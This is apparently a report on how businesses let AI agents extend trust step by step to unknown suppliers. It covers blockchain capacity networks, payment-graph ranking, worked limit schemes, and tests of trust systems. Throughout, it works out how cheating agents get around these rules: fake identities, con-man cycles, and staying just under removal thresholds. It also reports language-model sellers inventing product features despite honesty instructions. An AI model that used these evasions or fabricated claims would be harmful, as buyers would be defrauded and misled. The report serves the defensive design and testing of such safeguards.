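Bazaar was for marketplaces with a central operator. AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues designed for agents, uses a program on a blockchain instead. A buyer's software looks for a route through the network, and the program checks that the route has enough capacity. It then sends the payment and reserves the capacity in a single step, so two buyers can't rely on the same $20 at once.

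The buyer's feedback determines what happens to the capacity. After good feedback, the program releases it and adds a direct link from the buyer to the supplier, equal to the order amount. After bad feedback, it permanently removes the capacity from every link on the route. Neutral feedback or a missed deadline only releases the capacity. The buyer doesn't get its money back in any of these cases.

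Zhang and colleagues tested the limit on a network of 1,055 members they built from Ethereum transactions. They marked some parts of the network as dishonest and added up to 10,000 false identities to each. Exposure stayed at the capacity of the links leading into the dishonest part, whereas it grew in proportion to the number of identities under rules that added up positive reviews or sales. The test shows that the software applies the rule correctly. It is weaker evidence of how well the limit works against real cheats, which would focus on getting honest agents to give them links.

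The easiest way to get those links is to do some honest work. If the cheat in the example delivers the first $20 order, the buyer gains a direct $20 link to it and can still use the partner's link, so the next order can be $40. After a good $40 order, the limit is $80. A buyer that always orders the maximum the network allows would double its orders each time, which encourages a supplier with a *d* of 0.6 to wait for a bigger theft. The buyer can avoid doubling by raising its orders more slowly, since the network only sets a maximum.

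The cap also limits only how much is at risk at one time. If the buyer doesn't discover that a dataset is worthless until after the feedback deadline, AgentValve releases the $20 of capacity and the cheat can steal another $20. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest different deadlines for different services, but a longer deadline ties up capacity that honest suppliers could use.

A dishonest buyer can also buy from honest suppliers to build up some trust, then place orders through honest agents' links and destroy those links with false bad feedback. Zhang and colleagues prove that the capacity it destroys is at most the amount it has paid honest agents, multiplied by one less than the maximum number of links in a route. With a limit of six links, each dollar paid to honest agents could destroy up to $5 of capacity. The buyer can also block other buyers without destroying any links,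 by repeatedly reserving capacity and letting the deadline pass.

The limits mostly inconvenience honest traders, especially in a small network. The researchers tried 100 payments of up to about $12 between members of the Ethereum network. Even when a route could have ten links and the buyer could split the payment across eight routes, only half of the payments went through. For 44 of the 100, the network didn't have enough capacity whatever route the buyer chose. In denser artificial networks, nearly all payments succeeded under the same limits, so a larger market might have less trouble.

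AgentValve also costs too much for very small payments. A payment through a single direct link costs roughly 4 to 21 cents in Ethereum fees. That is acceptable for a $100 dataset, but most x402 payments are for less than ten cents.

### Ranking suppliers by who else pays them

Anduin uses the same mathematics to help a buyer choose among suppliers, but doesn't limit what the buyer spends. It needs no reviews or new links because it works from payments already on the blockchain. Ramji and colleagues, mostly at Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, collected records of 66 million x402 payments from 157 days between March and August 2026. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent.

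Anduin rates a supplier that is new to the buyer by looking for other customers of the buyer's existing suppliers. Suppose the dataset buyer has paid a mapping service $40, and another firm has paid the same service $10 and a new supplier $15. The new supplier's score is then $10, the smallest of the three amounts.

A cheat can easily create false firms that pay its own supplier, since it gets that money back. But to connect to the buyer, the false firms also have to pay the mapping service, which keeps the money. Ramji and colleagues prove that the cheat's score can't exceed what its false firms spend at the buyer's existing suppliers, however many firms it creates. The real cost may be a little lower, because the cheat receives maps for its $10 and may be able to use or sell them.

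They tested several versions of the ranking on 813 buyers. For each buyer, they checked whether the top-ranked supplier was the new one that the buyer later paid. They also calculated what it would cost a cheat to reach a given place in all 813 buyers' rankings.

| Ranking method | Put the buyer's next supplier first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
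| Number of customers in common with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, strict maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Strict maximum flow predicted the buyer's choice poorly because it gave many suppliers the same score. A supplier can't score more than the buyer has spent in total, and several often reach that limit. The amplified version raises the limit when several other firms have paid both an existing supplier and the new one. It predicted the buyer's choice about as well as counting shared customers did, and faking first place cost 23 times as much.

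The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent over 90 days, or about $10 per buyer. For the largest buyer, which had spent $12,612, first place cost only $291. A cheat that spent $291 and was then paid in advance for one $500 order would make a profit, so the buyer still needs a separate limit on first orders.

These dollar figures are a poor guide to markets with larger payments. Faking a rank would cost more if buyers spent more with their existing suppliers, but a cheat would also have more to steal, and nobody has measured whether the cost would stay at 20% of spending. The researchers could also compare the rankings with the actual choices of only 813 of the nearly 137,000 buyers, because no others went on to pay a new, established supplier within a month. The advantage over counting shared customers is more likely to carry over, because it comes from the money a cheat has to spend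 at honest suppliers.

The test also measured popularity rather than honesty. If a buyer's next supplier took the payment and delivered nothing, a ranking that put that supplier first would still count as correct.

The proof assumes that the cheat controls none of the suppliers the buyer already pays. A cheat that has filled one $5 order honestly breaks this assumption, because its false firms can then connect to the buyer by paying the cheat. Under strict maximum flow, this connection adds at most $5 to another false supplier's score. Under the amplified version, each false firm raises that limit, so the cheat could push the score much higher for little more than transaction fees.

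### The price for newcomers

A trust network can't distinguish an honest newcomer with no links from a false identity. The maximum flow to the newcomer is zero, so the buyer can't place even a $5 order through the network. Anduin can't rate a new supplier until a buyer with the right connections has paid it, and it can't rate anyone for a buyer that has no payment history. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with a list of approved suppliers, which means relying on whoever draws up the list.

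AgentValve lets a new supplier join by paying a fee. The network starts with a few members that everyone assumes are honest, and each can set aside some capacity for newcomers. A supplier that pays a non-refundable $20 gets a $20 link from one of these members. A cheat gains nothing from this, because it would pay $20 for the chance to steal $20. An honest dataset supplier earns $6 on a $20 order, so it needs four orders to recover the fee. The scheme depends on choosing the founding members well, because a dishonest one could give links to any number of false identities.

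A buyer could instead set aside a fixed amount for suppliers with no links, perhaps $50 a week for ten orders of $5. These suppliers must share the $50, since a separate $5 limit for each would let 1,000 false identities take $5,000. The shared limit protects the buyer but does little for an honest newcomer. If the buyer picked ten suppliers at random from 1,000 false identities and one honest start-up, the start-up would have about a 1% chance of getting an order.

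## How do the parts fit into one working scheme?

A buyer that deals with strangers has to combine these precautions into rules its software can apply to every order. The scheme below does this for the dataset buyer. The figures are illustrative, and a firm would choose its own.

### The rules

The software stores separate limits for each supplier on money, data and access to the firm's systems. Money limits start at $10 and double at each step up to $640. A supplier with a money limit below $80 is on probation.

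1. A new supplier with a verified name starts at $10. It sees only public or made-up data and can't reach the firm's systems.
2. The buyer places an order only if the price is within the supplier's limit. Suppliers on probation also share a joint cap of $100, which covers all their unchecked orders plus whatever their failed orders have cost the buyer in the past thirty days.
3. A delivery counts towards promotion once the buyer has checked it, and only if the order used at least 80% of the limit.
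4. After three counted deliveries, the money limit rises one step and the count restarts.
5. A proven theft cuts every limit to zero. An unexplained bad delivery lowers the money limit by two steps, though not below $10, and restarts the count. A second one within the next ten orders cuts every limit to zero. If average quality over the last six orders falls below the agreed standard, the money limit drops one step.
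6. After sixty days without an order, the money limit drops one step, then another every thirty days until it reaches $10. A limit of zero stays at zero.
7. If the supplier announces a new model or new instructions, its money limit drops one step and it has to pass a fresh sample job. Under a new owner, it starts again at $10.
8. A supplier can appeal against a demotion. A person decides, and the lower limit applies in the meantime.

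Whatever the supplier's limits, a person must approve any action the firm couldn't undo, and the buying agent treats everything the supplier sends as data, never as instructions.

### Ten trades

Here is how the money limit might move for one supplier.

| Trade | Limit | Order | Result | Limit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $10 | Good | $10 |
| 2 | $10 | $10 | Good | $10 |
| 3 | $10 | $10 | Good | $20 |
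| 4 | $20 | $5 | Good, but too small to count | $20 |
| 5 | $20 | $20 | Good | $20 |
| 6 | $20 | $20 | Good | $20 |
| 7 | $20 | $20 | Good | $40 |
| 8 | $40 | $40 | Half the rows are missing and the rest are useless without them | $10 |
| 9 | $10 | $10 | Good | $20, after an appeal |
| 10 | $20 | $20 | Good | $20 |

The eighth delivery could be a theft or an honest fault. Suppose one in ten suppliers that reach $40 is dishonest, a fifth of those steal their first $40 order, and honest suppliers fail 2% of the time. Out of 1,000 such suppliers, 20 would steal and 18 would fail honestly. If the thieves would steal again, the buyer would lose about $17 on average by placing another $40 order after such a failure. A $10 order risks much less, and even a thief at this stage has delivered at that price before.

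The buyer had made $19 on the first seven trades, so the failure puts it $21 behind. The supplier then appeals. It shows that its upload broke off halfway, and sends the complete file. The reviewer accepts this but thinks the supplier should have checked the upload, so restores only one of the two lost steps. The buyer now has its data, so the $40 no longer counts against the joint cap.

The reviewer could be wrong, since a thief might send the rest of the file only because the buyer complained. Restoring one step instead of two limits the harm from that mistake.

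Suppose instead that the supplier steals the $40 and doesn't appeal. It could return to $40 orders by completing three at $10 and three at $20, then steal another $40. That would be its second failure within ten orders, so the buyer would drop it. The supplier would have stolen $80 in total, and the buyer would have made about $37 on the supplier's good deliveries.

The same rule sometimes penalizes honest suppliers. A supplier that fails 2% of the time has an 18% chance of failing again within ten orders of its first failure, and one that fails 10% of the time has a 65% chance. A buyer may be happy to lose the second, careless supplier, but the first needs to be able to appeal.

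### Why trust falls faster than it rises

In the dataset example, one theft costs as much as five honest deals earn. A failure is also stronger evidence than a success, because honest suppliers rarely send worthless files, while patient cheats send good ones too.

*AgentCap* (2026), a security system for a firm's own agents, shows how lopsided such a rule can be. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8. A normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, while an anomaly, such as an action that the system blocks, cuts the score by 30%. One anomaly lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal outcomes to recover. After a second anomaly in a row, the agent loses the right to change data, and after a third, the system isolates it.

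The penalty can be too harsh on agents that make honest mistakes. If 5% of an agent's outcomes looked anomalous and it were allowed to keep working, its score would average about 0.39 in the long run, low enough that it would lose the right to change data. At 1%, its score would average 0.77. A buyer should know roughly how often honest suppliers fail before choosing the penalty.

A rule that reacts only to sudden trouble also misses slow decline. In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that moves between six levels of authority as its readiness score changes. The agent needs three good readings in a row to move up a level, but loses authority immediately if its score falls by more than 0.1 between two readings. In 100 simulated runs with a sudden decline, this rule cut the agent's authority two readings earlier than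 a rule that waited for three bad readings in a row.

When the researchers then spread the same decline over 5 to 20 readings, the fast rule cut authority only in the few runs that still contained a large single drop. Under the fast rule, the agent had more authority than its score justified for an average of 16 to 19 of the 20 readings in the period of decline, compared with about 10 under the slower rule.

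Similarly, a supplier whose files get slightly worse each time could escape the dataset buyer's penalty for a bad delivery, so the buyer also checks average quality over the last six orders.

### Why only orders near the limit count

The buyer learns little from the $5 order in trade 4 about how the supplier will behave at $20. If small orders counted, a cheat could earn a $640 limit with 18 one-cent orders. Under the 80% rule, it has to fill at least $1,512 in orders honestly to reach that limit.

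Even a full-sized order is imperfect evidence, because three good deliveries at $20 don't prove that the supplier will deliver at $40. But each promotion allows orders only twice as large as those the supplier has already delivered.

By the growth condition, doubling the order size after every three deliveries is about as good at making impatient cheats steal the first order as raising every order by 16%. It also reaches $640 sooner, after 18 deliveries instead of 28. But a supplier that turns dishonest just before a doubling has a strong reason to wait for the larger order before stealing.

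The rules on absence and change also deal with evidence that no longer fits. A supplier that returns after six months may be running on different software, so its old deliveries count for less. A supplier can also hide a change of model, and has more reason to do so if admitting it would mean a large loss of trust. The scheme therefore moves a supplier down only one step for an announced change. If the buyer discovers a concealed change, the buyer can treat it as an unexplained failure.

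### Data and system access

A supplier that has handled $100 orders well hasn't shown that the buyer can trust it with customer records. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a design for firms that run many agents of their own, similarly attaches trust to each skill instead of to the agent. A sales agent might judge on its own which customers are worth pursuing, while a person still has to carry out any contract terms it drafts.

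A useful track record is much harder to build for data than for money. A buyer soon notices a worthless file, but it may never learn that a supplier kept a copy of its records or sold them. Thirty orders without a known leak are therefore weak evidence that the supplier protects data. The buyer could plant an email address that appears nowhere else and watch for messages to it, but a careful thief might never use that address. Limits on the data a supplier receives should depend less on the number of good deliveries and more on contracts, audits and whether the supplier needs the real data.

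Access to systems can rise in steps that the buyer can reverse. A supplier might first return a file, then read a copy of a database, then edit that copy. No step lets the supplier write to the live database, send out the customer list or make a payment that nobody can recall. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper on how agents should hand work to one another, also argue for stricter control of tasks whose effects nobody can undo. They suggest that tasks needing little sensitive background are easier to give to less trusted agents.

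A person may still approve something harmful. But if a person is asked each time, a supplier doesn't automatically gain the power to do unlimited damage after two hundred good deliveries.

The buying agent should treat a supplier's messages with the same caution however good the supplier's record is, since a familiar supplier can pass on a stranger's instructions. If the agent obeyed its most trusted suppliers, they would be the most useful ones for an attacker to hijack.

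For the same reason, the limits should be kept in ordinary software that the buying agent can't edit. *The Agentic Company OS* doesn't let language-model agents change its trust settings. Letting the model decide would also make the firm's policy depend on which model it used. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) reports that more capable models cut their checks on a proven partner by roughly 60% to 85%, while smaller ones hardly adjusted. Agents that kept checking everything were more likely to fail through indecision than through misplaced trust, so refusing to trust wasn't a safe default.

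### Why newcomers share a cap

Under the joint cap, the buyer can lose at most $100 to suppliers on probation in any thirty days, however many there are, as long as the buyer detects every failure when it checks the orders. Separate $10 limits wouldn't stop a cheat with many false identities. The cap has to count past failures as well as open orders. Otherwise, a group of cheats could take $100, wait for the buyer to discover the theft, and take another $100 the next day.

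The cap also slows honest newcomers. Two suppliers with open $40 orders leave only $20 for everyone else, so the buyer needs to check deliveries quickly to free up room. A cheat that steals the full $100 also shuts out every other newcomer for a month, which could suit an established supplier that wants less competition. The buyer can reduce this problem by exempting orders that a bond fully covers from the cap.

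The cap also doesn't stop a group of agents that is willing to wait. Ten agents under one owner could each make nine counted deliveries, leave probation with limits of $80 each, and then steal $800 between them. If they all waited until they reached the top of the ladder, they could steal $6,400. A second, larger cap on suppliers that share an owner or a model would limit this, but only if the buyer knows what they share.

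### Two Internet-Drafts

Two proposals from 2026 share many rules. *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026; first version May, latest September) describes how an organisation could adjust the authority of its own agents. *Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026; second version August) sets spending limits for agents that make payments. Both are individual Internet-Drafts, not IETF standards.

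| Rule | Sato | Sharif |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets a score | An organisation's own agent | An agent that pays |
| Starting point | 0.5 on each of five scores | Not specified |
| Promotion | At least 20 sessions, then a person's approval | 0.5 points per successful payment, with minimum waits between levels |
| Demotion | One level at a time, with a person's approval in serious cases | 2 to 20 points per incident |
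| Absence | Scores drift towards 0.5 | 10 to 30 points off until the agent is active again |
| Joint cap | None | Covers all of one developer's agents, but gives no amount |
| New model | No reset | No reset |
| Appeal | None, though a person can excuse some faults with outside causes | None |

Sato's five scores measure whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results, whether it asks for human help at the right moments, whether it finishes its work, how often it has to reverse its own decisions, and whether it adapts after a refusal. The scores come from a signed log that the organisation's control software writes and the agent can't change.

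A buyer has no such log for a supplier's agent, so it can't see how often the agent consults a person or reverses a decision before delivery. It can see whether the supplier finishes orders and corrects a file after a complaint, and it can compare the supplier's claimed accuracy with the accuracy the buyer measures.

Two of Sato's rules would also need changing for outside suppliers. The introduction allows authority to be cut automatically after very bad behaviour, but the detailed rules allow this only in the mildest category and require a person's approval for the rest. A buyer dealing with a possible thief should lower the limit before reviewing the case. The draft also contradicts itself on inactive suppliers, because one clause forbids a score from rising without new evidence and another lets a score below 0.5 gradually rise. Under the second clause, a supplier could recover from a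 bad score by staying inactive, without changing its name.

The minimum of 20 sessions is less demanding than it looks. In Sato's worked example, an agent is promoted after 30 sessions with a judgement score of 0.88, but that score is based on only three requests for human help. Many sessions can still provide little relevant evidence, just as many $5 orders can.

Sato's idea of having a person approve every promotion makes sense for an agent with wide authority inside a firm, but it is too expensive at the bottom of the dataset ladder. If a reviewer costs $30 an hour, a five-minute review costs $2.50, which is more than the $2 profit on a $10 order. The buyer could automate the lower steps and require a person's approval above $160. It could also keep separate records for different types of work, as Sato suggests.

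Sharif's draft scores the agent that pays, and its explicit money limits protect against that agent. The draft could help a marketplace contain a stolen or misbehaving buying agent, but it doesn't help the dataset buyer judge whether a supplier will deliver.

An agent's score runs from 0 to 100. It combines five measures, including time in service and past anomalies, with a bonus or penalty of up to 30 points for recent conduct. The limit per payment is zero below 20 points, $10 from 20, $100 from 40, $1,000 from 60 and $50,000 from 80.

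Every successful payment adds half a point, whatever its size, so sixty one-cent payments earn the same full 30-point bonus as sixty $1,000 payments. Payments between one developer's agents earn nothing, but a cheat might get around this with a second developer account. The minimum waits of 7, 14 and 30 days prevent a rapid climb, but a patient agent could still go from the $10 level to the $50,000 level in 51 days. Sharif acknowledges the problem and relies on the upper limit, extra auditing and the cost of behaving well for that long.

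The last promotion multiplies the limit by fifty. The draft treats a payment of more than five times an agent's historical average as an anomaly, which should expose a sudden jump. But the penalty for one anomaly is only five points, and the draft doesn't specify whether to block the payment.

If an agent makes three payments within an hour that each use more than 85% of its limit, the system treats them as an attempt to probe it and blocks the agent. An honest agent that needed its full $10 limit three times in an hour would also be blocked. The dataset scheme treats transactions near the limit as the most useful evidence, so a market that combined the two approaches would need to distinguish normal use of a limit from probing.

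The penalty for absence is weak too. An agent with 85 points that disappears for ninety days falls to 55, which lowers its limit from $50,000 to $100. Contrary to Sharif's claim, the penalty effectively sends an agent to the bottom level only if it has fewer than 50 points. The penalty ends when the agent resumes activity, so a single small payment might restore the old limit. Sharif doesn't specify whether the minimum waits apply then.

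Neither draft documents anyone using its rules in live trade between firms. Sharif points to a software package that implements the scoring, which is evidence that the rules can run but not that they catch cheats. *AgentCap* and *The Agentic Company OS* are designs for a firm's own agents, so neither is a deployed example of trust between counterparties.

### Who should keep the score?

The dataset buyer keeps its own record, which nobody can fill with fake reviews and which reflects the work it needs. But an honest supplier has to start at $10 with every new customer, and the buyer can't see what the supplier owes to others. If fifty buyers each place a $40 order with the same dishonest supplier, it can steal $2,000 in an afternoon, even though every buyer has kept to its own limit.

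A marketplace can see all fifty orders and cap their total. It can also let a supplier work through the stages of trust once instead of fifty times. However, a marketplace that earns fees from busy suppliers may be slow to demote them, and a supplier that leaves may lose its record.

A marketplace that relies on an outside scoring service also needs a plan for when the service goes down. Sharif recommends turning away new agents and using the last known scores for familiar ones. This is cautious, but it means an outage hurts newcomers most.

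The third option is a rating body that scores agents for many marketplaces and buyers. The October 2026 version of Hood's draft invites credit bureaus such as Experian and Equifax to do this. These bureaus already collect evidence from many sources and have procedures for disputing and correcting a score. But the draft doesn't define an appeal procedure for agents, and it leaves each buyer to decide what limit to set for each score.

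Hood also warns against scores that mainly measure compliance with the rating body's own policies. Such a score shows whether the rating body trusts the agent, which may have little to do with whether the agent delivers good data.

In their drafts, Hood and Sharif disagree about how much of a score should be public. Hood recommends publishing the method and the separate parts of each score so that buyers can examine them. Sharif would hide the parts from the public, because an attacker could find the weakest one and target it. But Sharif would let an agent's owner see them, so a dishonest owner could still do this. Secrecy mainly keeps the information from outsiders, including buyers that might otherwise notice that a good score rests on poor evidence.

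Even an accurate rating can't replace a joint cap, because a rating body that knows only about completed orders can give a supplier a good score while fifty buyers are relying on it at the same time. Someone also has to track the open orders.

Who can enforce a cap across buyers depends on where the agents meet. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems governed by one organisation, shared environments where several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A marketplace with common rules can enforce the cap. On the open internet, buyers would need shared infrastructure, such as a network that reserves capacity for each order, as AgentValve does.

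The buyer should still set its own limits, because only it knows what a failure would cost. It could raise a newcomer's first limit from $10 to $20 if the newcomer has a good outside rating, then base later limits on the deliveries it receives. If the rating was wrong, the buyer loses at most an extra $10 on the first order.

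## How are staged trust schemes tested, and what have the tests found?

The dataset buyer can test its scheme by running simulated suppliers through the rules before it deals with real ones. It needs to know how much a cheat can take before the buyer stops it, how much profit the cheat makes, how many honest newcomers the rules wrongly exclude, and how long an honest newcomer takes to reach full trust. A scheme can do well on some of these measures by doing badly on others. For example, one that refused every stranger would lose nothing to new cheats but would exclude every honest newcomer.

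### An attack on the dataset scheme

This example assumes a supplier that knows the rules and looks for ways around them. It also assumes that the buyer always orders up to the limit and can tell when a file is useless but can't prove theft. The example leaves out appeals and the check on average quality to keep the sums simple.

The supplier makes 18 good deliveries to reach the $640 limit, then steals the next order. Its limit falls to $160. Six more good deliveries take it back to $640, and it steals again. That is its second failure within ten orders, so the buyer drops it.

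| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Buyer's loss before it drops the cheat | $1,280 stolen, or $614 after the buyer's profit on good deliveries |
| Cheat's profit after costs | $2,279 over 26 orders, compared with $2,103 for an honest supplier |
| Honest suppliers wrongly dropped | About 26% within 100 orders, if 2% of their deliveries fail |
| Time to full trust | At least 18 orders |

The cheat ends up only $176 ahead, and an honest supplier would overtake it on the next order. The 26% is more worrying because it means the scheme depends heavily on appeals to keep good suppliers.

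The cheat can do more damage if it also steals a $320 order while it is still building trust, then delivers honestly until that failure no longer counts against it. This raises the buyer's loss from $614 to $662, an increase that a tester who tried only the obvious attack would have missed.

A more patient cheat can stay in the scheme forever by filling ten orders honestly after each theft. Stealing a $640 order instead of filling it earns the supplier an extra $448, but the lower limits that follow reduce its profit by $720 over the next six orders. Because those losses come later, the theft is still profitable for any supplier with a *d* below about 0.85. If the buyer permanently dropped suppliers after one theft, a *d* of 0.7 would be enough to keep them honest.

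A supplier with a *d* of 0.8 would therefore steal every eleventh order, and the buyer would make $160 on each set of eleven instead of $1,408. Counting failures over thirty orders instead of ten would reduce the thefts to one order in 31. But it would also raise the share of honest suppliers dropped within 100 orders from 26% to 45%.

### Why a high average can mislead

Many published tests report accuracy, the share of agents or messages that a scheme judges correctly. A hypothetical test might include 90 honest suppliers, nine careless cheats that each steal their first $10 order, and one patient cheat that steals $640. A scheme that misjudges only the patient cheat would be 99% accurate, even though that cheat takes 88% of the stolen money.

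The average also depends on the tester's chosen mix of attackers. In a real market, cheats would drop the strategies that fail and copy the one that works. A test with a fixed set of attackers leaves out this adaptation, so its average is a poor guide to what would happen once cheats had learned the rules.

### Early tests

By the mid-2000s, researchers had proposed many methods for software agents to judge one another but had no common way to compare those methods. Fullam, Klos and colleagues, in *A specification of the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed*, described a platform for experiments and competitions. Agents appraised paintings for clients and could buy opinions about the paintings, and information about other agents' reputations, from rivals.

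ART worked well as a competition but less well for testing a single trust system. Every agent both bought and sold, which made it hard to isolate the effect of one seller's strategy. All transactions also had the same price, so no agent could behave well on small deals and then cheat on a large one.

Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, simulated a market without these restrictions. It had 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third followed whichever strategy the researchers were testing. Buyers paid in advance and discovered any cheating 14 days later. They always reported their experiences truthfully, which gave the trust systems an advantage.

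Kerr and Cohen tested five systems. Tran and Cohen's system used only the buyer's own experience, while the beta system pooled the experience of all buyers. TRAVOS and Yu and Singh's system consulted other buyers when the buyer had too little experience of its own. Basic Trunits, Kerr and Cohen's own design, gave sellers units of trust and locked some up during each sale, which limited how much a seller could have at stake at once.

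The table shows a cheat's average profit as a percentage of an honest seller's, over the second half of a 1,000-day simulation.

| Strategy | Tran and Cohen | Beta | TRAVOS | Yu and Singh | Basic Trunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat at random | 122% | 63% | 58% | 82% | 0% |
| Deliver for 45 days, cheat for 15, change accounts | 139% | 59% | 74% | 270% | 101% |
| Deliver small sales, cheat on large ones | 146% | 126% | 225% | 200% | 35% |
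| Always cheat, and keep changing accounts | 5,573% | 229% | 310% | 263% | 292% |
| All of the deliberate strategies at once | 6,765% | 288% | 613% | 723% | 578% |

Four of the five systems made honesty more profitable than cheating when tested against sellers who cheated at random. All five failed against a seller that ran the deliberate strategies at the same time through different accounts. The seller didn't need to know which system it faced, because the strategies that worked brought in sales and the others cost it nothing.

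Basic Trunits is the closest of the five to staged trust. It held up well against sellers that cheated only on large sales, because a large sale required more units than a small one. But it gave every new account some units to start with, so a banned seller could return under a new name and use them. This supports tying trust to the size of the order, but shows that doing so isn't enough when sellers can easily get new names.

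A seller could exploit these systems without cheating, by offering the same goods through many accounts. This crowded out competitors and earned the seller three to five times as much as a seller with one account.

Dishonest sellers were unusually common in this market, which probably made cheating harder to control. But Kerr and Cohen guessed at the details of each cheating strategy, so a cheat that adjusted them might have done even better. They also point out that a system may have weaknesses even if their attacks on it fail. In a follow-up paper, Kerr and Cohen (2009) proposed the market as a general testbed for trust systems.

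### The con man

A cheat that knows the formula can calculate exactly how much good behaviour it needs. Salehi-Abari and White (2010), in *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*, studied a "con man" that delivers until its score reaches a chosen level, cheats once, rebuilds the score and cheats again. Under the beta model, returning to a score of *T* after each cheat takes

*T* / (1 − *T*)

good trades. That is four trades for a score of 0.8 and nine for 0.9, however many times the con man has already cheated.

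With $100 orders, a buyer that accepts a score of 0.8 earns $80 from the four good deliveries and then loses $100, a net loss of $20 per cycle. A buyer that requires 0.9 gains $80 per cycle. But the con man still makes $70 more per cycle than it would by delivering every order, so the stricter threshold protects the buyer but doesn't make honesty more profitable than cheating.

Harsher penalties force a con man to make more good trades before each cheat, but they don't stop it from regaining trust and cheating again. Yu and Singh's system raises a seller's score for good conduct and lowers it for bad. With a reward of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.2, the con man needs three good trades per cheat. With a reward of 0.025 and a penalty of 0.35, it needs 18. Salehi-Abari and White prove that a con man can exploit this system and three other kinds indefinitely, though it has to know the settings of some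 of them.

Under the proposed rule, AER, each cheat permanently increases the penalty for cheating again and shrinks the reward for good behaviour, so trust takes longer to recover each time. With a starting reward of 0.1, a starting penalty of 0.2 and an adjustment factor of 0.1, the con man needs 4 good trades to recover after its first cheat, then 8, 15, 30 and 66 after the next four.

The dataset scheme could use the same idea by lowering a supplier's limit by two steps after one unexplained failure, three after the next, and so on. This would also penalize honest suppliers heavily if they were unlucky more than once. A bigger weakness of AER is that a con man can get the original settings back by taking a new name. The proof also counts trades regardless of size, so a con man could rebuild its score on cheap orders.

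### Removing an agent that keeps misbehaving

With language-model agents, a buyer can also examine the content of a supplier's messages, not only its deliveries. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, propose A-Trust, which uses a model's attention, the numbers that determine how strongly it weighs each part of a text. They found that attention patterns differed when a message was false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written, and they trained simple classifiers to recognise each problem.

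The tests used teams of agents that answered questions or wrote code together while an attacker corrupted one agent or its messages. Most agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and some on GPT-4o. In the main tests with Llama, A-Trust flagged 77% to 90% of malicious messages. It also flagged 7% to 10% of messages in runs without an attack.

A-Trust's false alarms would be a problem in ordinary trade. If one message in a hundred were malicious, and A-Trust caught 84% of those and flagged 8% of the harmless ones, about nine in ten of its warnings would be false.

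He and colleagues also kept a record for each agent and removed it if more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries broke a rule. This removed every attacker they tested and no harmless agents. In one set of tests, an attack that made the team of agents refuse to do its work succeeded 90% of the time without protection and 2% with it.

But these attackers misbehaved persistently. A supplier that knew the rule could steal 16 of every 20 orders and stay, even if the buyer detected every theft, because that is exactly 80%. At $100 an order, the buyer would lose $1,600 and earn $80. The filter on individual messages might block some of the harm, but it wouldn't help against a supplier that writes polite, accurate messages and delivers a worthless file.

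He and colleagues discuss attackers that adapt but did not test any. They argue that an attacker without access to the trust scores couldn't easily tune its messages. That seems reasonable for a closed team, but a supplier on the open market could learn a lot by watching which of its accounts buyers drop.

### Agents that turn bad later

DynaTrust, a system by Li and colleagues, counts bad conduct more heavily than good. An agent whose score falls below 0.3 loses its connections to the rest of the team.

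In tests with five models and four systems for running teams of agents, DynaTrust stopped 92.4% of attacks on average and wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless tasks. A version that isolated agents after a single failure stopped slightly more attacks, 94.8%, but wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless tasks. The agents completed 66.5% of their legitimate work under that version, compared with 84.9% under DynaTrust.

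With the changing trust score switched off, DynaTrust's screening of instructions still stopped between 75% and 88% of attacks, depending on the model and the team.

The score reacted slowly. In a run of 100 turns with 20 attacks, it fell after an attack on turn 7 but didn't drop low enough to isolate the agent until turn 69. This delay may be acceptable when the screening blocks most attacks, but a buyer that relied on the score alone would lose money on every attack before turn 69.

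The attackers responded to fixed triggers and did not plan around their scores. If one bad act counts ten times as much as a good one, an agent that behaves well five times between attacks has a long-run score of 5/(5 + 10), or 0.33, and could continue this pattern forever, like the con man.

When DynaTrust isolates an agent, it substitutes a copy with the same role, a clean memory and a new trust score. This makes sense inside a firm if the agent's memory was the problem, but an outside supplier given the same treatment could erase a bad record without penalty.

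### Sellers that invent product features

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a penalty in a simulated marketplace where language models wrote product listings. The models often claimed features that the products didn't have. When they faced competition, 63% to 80% of the features they added were false, even when they were told to be honest.

The marketplace can't check every claim, so it relies on complaints, some of which are mistaken. Yang and colleagues' rule lowers a seller's reputation by

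*c* (1 + *λr*) × max(0, *D* − *τ*),

where *D* is the complaint rate, *r* is the seller's reputation from 0 to 1, and *c* sets the overall severity. The allowance *τ* forgives the complaints that even an honest seller would get. In the tests it was about 7.5%, so a complaint rate of 5% cost a seller nothing. *λ* was about 3.6, which made the penalty for the same excess complaints 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with none. Yang and colleagues wanted this because they assume buyers are less likely to question a trusted seller's claims.

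Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 96% under the beta system and 91% under a constant penalty. This result depends on the marketplace accurately estimating how often complaints are mistaken.

The penalty protected buyers mainly by reducing dishonest sellers' sales. By itself, it hardly changed what the sellers wrote. They became more honest only when their software also responded to a drop in their rating by adding a note suggesting that they reconsider their recent changes. With a version that stored the lesson, false claims fell by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. But the note is part of the seller's software, so a dishonest principal could leave it out.

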